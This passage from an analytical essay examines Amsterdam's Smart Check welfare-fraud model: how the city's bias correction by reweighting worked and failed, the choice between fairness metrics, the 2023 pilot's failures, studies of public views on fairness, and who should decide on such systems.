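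Lighthouse Reports obtained results for gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the correction widened that gap. A city spokesperson later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The city could not have detected this gap with any metric, because a metric compares only the groups an analyst selects.

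Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised the related objection that equality between nationalities and between sexes doesn't guarantee equality for migrant women. For example, if a model assesses 100 people in each of four groups and wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 non-Dutch men and 20 non-Dutch women, it wrongly flags 15% of each sex and each nationality group, but twice as many non-Dutch women as non-Dutch men. De Zwart added that one could keep dividing people further, such as by postal code. The city could never have checked every combination, so it needed reasons to pick some, such as a history of mistreatment. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. That was a good reason to start with nationality, but not to check only nationality.

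A difference between groups can also have causes that the city shouldn't hold against anyone. Suppose non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes because the forms are in a language they learned as adults. Or suppose people who can't find stable housing have more registered addresses, which makes their records harder to verify. The model could be accurate in both cases. Someone who thinks only accuracy matters would let it flag these applicants more often, but someone who objects to placing an extra burden on people who are already disadvantaged would not, and might send a translator instead of an investigator.

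The city did not address this question in its correction. Its data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. They did the reverse for cases that had needed no investigation. For example, if 60% of one group's cases and 47% of the other's are labeled investigation-worthy, a designer can equalize the two rates at 53.5% by counting each investigation-worthy case as 0.89 of a case in the first group and 1.14 in the second, and adjusting the remaining cases to match.

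After the reweighting, the model learns from data in which the groups are closer to equal. One could justify this by arguing that the original labels were wrong, or that they were right but reflected causes that shouldn't count. The city needed one of these arguments but relied instead on the result, a smaller gap in wrong flags. If the labels were right and reflected causes that should count, the reweighting taught the model something false for no good reason.

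### Which errors matter, and how to share them

The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of being investigated without cause evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure had more to do with the efficiency of the predictions than with their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The objection to the false discovery rate is sound, because equalizing it puts almost no limit on the gap in flags. But the city's reasoning supports the false positive *rate* at least as well as the false positive *share*, and the two are easy to confuse. Lighthouse Reports defines them separately but sometimes uses "rate" when it is discussing the city's metric, which is the share. They are related as follows:

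false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − label rate)

The share divides the number of wrong flags by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. The rate divides it by only the number of people whose applications were in order. If those people are the ones with a claim to be left alone, the rate is the better measure of how the city treats them.

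The two measures can even differ on which group is worse off. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. If instead the model had flagged non-Dutch applicants at the Dutch rates, both for people who needed investigating and for people who didn't, the false positive rates would have been equal. But the shares would have been 10.4% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, so the city's test would have shown a bias against the Dutch.

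The share is easier to calculate because an agency has to investigate only the people it flagged. To calculate the rate, it must also know how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing wrong. That may be a good reason to monitor the share, but it isn't the reason the city gave.

After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. It is common, and in the example with equal error rates, the gap in false discovery rates would have grown from 6 points to 11. But a perfect model would have removed both error gaps and cut the flagging gap from 18.5 points to 12.7. The original model had plenty of room to improve. Its predictions matched the labels for 58% of non-Dutch applicants,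 slightly fewer than if it had flagged all of them.

Spreading wrongful investigations evenly is also a strictly egalitarian goal, and a city can reach it by wrongly investigating more Dutch people. Other patterns of justice would have ruled that out. A sufficientarian could set a ceiling, such as 3% of any group, and someone applying maximin would try to minimize the share wrongly flagged in the worst-affected group. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations overall, but it treated this as an efficiency goal and tested fairness separately. A model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would therefore have passed its fairness test.

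The city's internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than its caseworkers, so the city seemed to lose no accuracy by using it.

### What failed in the pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than the old process had, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, as the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

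The threshold caused some of this. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, and it had learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. In the old process, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applications really needed investigating, and that nothing else changed. The odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data then shrink by a factor of about 13 for live applications. A score of 0.56 looks like "more likely than not", but it would mean roughly a 9% chance that an application needs investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

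A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags without necessarily changing who received them. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain. The reweighting had balanced the model on older applications, and the new ones may have differed in ways that upset the balance. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six with no underlying difference. More data could have settled this, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing.

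These were failures of data and engineering, and choosing a different metric would not have prevented them. Even if the city had met its stated goal, other problems would have remained because they concern values. The city would still have corrected for nationality and overlooked parents, and let a blameless non-Dutch applicant face a higher risk than a blameless Dutch one wherever the label rates differed. The Participation Council's main objection was also about values. In March 2022, before the first bias results, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when so few applications were fraudulent. Most of that objection would have applied even to an accurate, balanced pilot.

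Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since the city stopped using the model because it failed a fairness test, then returned to a process that had failed the same test. One could defend this on the grounds that caseworkers flagged fewer people, or that a person is easier to argue with than a score, but the city would have to make that case. It has promised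 a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### Which metrics do people prefer?

If the choice of metric depends on values, an agency might ask people which metric they consider fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) made an early attempt at this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruiting 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about skin cancer. In each test, a participant saw ten imaginary people, their true outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then chose the more discriminatory algorithm. Software picked up to 20 tests for each participant to find which of four metrics best matched their choices.

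The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Instead, statistical parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, and no other metric matched more than 4%. Statistical parity may have matched so many people because it is the easiest to see, since you can judge it by counting predictions without checking what really happened. When the researchers showed smaller groups all four measures, statistical parity still matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. In a separate survey, people gave accuracy more weight, and equality less, when a mistake could shorten someone's life.

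Newer studies have produced very different answers. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight metrics to 26 people without AI expertise and asked them to assess a credit-rating model. Participants chose which features mattered, matched each one with a metric, and decided how much unfairness to tolerate. None of the 128 pairs of features and metrics used statistical parity. The most common choice, with 31 pairs, was counterfactual fairness. In this study, that meant a person's result stays the same if you change one feature, such as age, and leave everything else alone. In another 28 pairs, participants designed their own metric, usually by combining existing ones.

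Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. They were also strict. For equalized odds between foreign and native workers, for example, they accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. And they cared about features that no discrimination law covers. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for having registered a telephone number.

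Their favourite metric would have worked poorly in Amsterdam. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so changing only an applicant's nationality wouldn't have changed her score. The original model would have passed despite its 18.5-point gap.

People's judgements also depend on what they believe about causes. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% for both, and one 88% for A and 78% for B. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They preferred equal results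 when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models.

Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept disparities that seem to have legitimate causes. That fits the role of factual beliefs in a worldview, but the result is strange as moral advice. A system that was 88% accurate for both races would help Race B without harming Race A, so it is hard to see why anyone should think it less fair. The researchers suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. The statistical evidence for this preference was fairly weak, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the checks on their answers.

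The public is divided on policies that deliberately favour disadvantaged groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people on hiring and criminal justice. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated algorithms that favoured disadvantaged groups as highly as ones that ignored group membership, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as algorithms that favoured the privileged. Part of the disagreement was factual, because people had different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalized.

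Self-interest also affects people's judgments of fairness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if they had read that it was biased against a particular group.

An agency can't use such results to determine the right metric. The share of people whose choices matched statistical parity ranges from 85% to none, depending on the scenario and on how the researchers asked. Surveys can show which arguments people haven't yet heard and which policies they are likely to resist, but a metric's popularity doesn't justify it, just as a majority of lenders couldn't make it fair to refuse Rosa.

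### Who should decide

Asking "the public" also leaves open whose answers count. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would let an AI program decide welfare claims if it was faster than a public servant but wrongly rejected more applicants. They didn't ask about fairness metrics.

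In a representative American sample of 987 people, participants who gave their own view accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But people receiving benefits were less willing than others to use the program, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The British study of 1,462 people, with nearly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, found a similar difference of 5.7 points.

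The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. In Britain, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 4.2 points, even though they earned a bonus for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no detectable difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. In the American sample, both groups' guesses were off by similar amounts, so the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse is mixed. A third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, found that claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

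These differences are modest, but they matter for the common shortcut of relying on other people to represent claimants. An official who has never claimed benefits may sincerely try to represent claimants and still get their views wrong, and a survey of the whole population will mostly record the views of people who will never need the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) links the findings to Smart Check and calls for vulnerable groups to take part in designing such systems.

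Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but it had no power to stop the project and withdrew after about six months. The city's data protection officer, a commission on personal data and Deloitte all approved the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, felt the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought the technical protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

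Courts can overrule all of these bodies, but mostly after the fact and on narrower grounds. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The court found that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025). A court can forbid a system on such grounds without deciding how a lawful one should distribute its errors among groups.

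The eight decisions call for different kinds of authority. People with data need to determine whether the labels are accurate and what a score of 0.56 means in practice, because neither a vote nor a survey can answer those questions. Benefit recipients know better than data scientists how much a home visit harms someone who has done nothing wrong. Elected representatives should decide whether to accept that harm to save money, which groups to protect and which causes to excuse. These are choices about how a city treats its residents, so they should be made in public, before the data scientists begin.

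One reason to give claimants a veto is that they bear the burden of a wrong flag. But taxpayers and future applicants also have a stake, and de Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved any version of Smart Check. That may be true, but the council might have been right to refuse. A weaker rule would require the city to answer the claimants' objections before a vote. Under that rule, Amsterdam would have had to explain in 2022 why it needed to score every applicant to find the 3% who were committing fraud.
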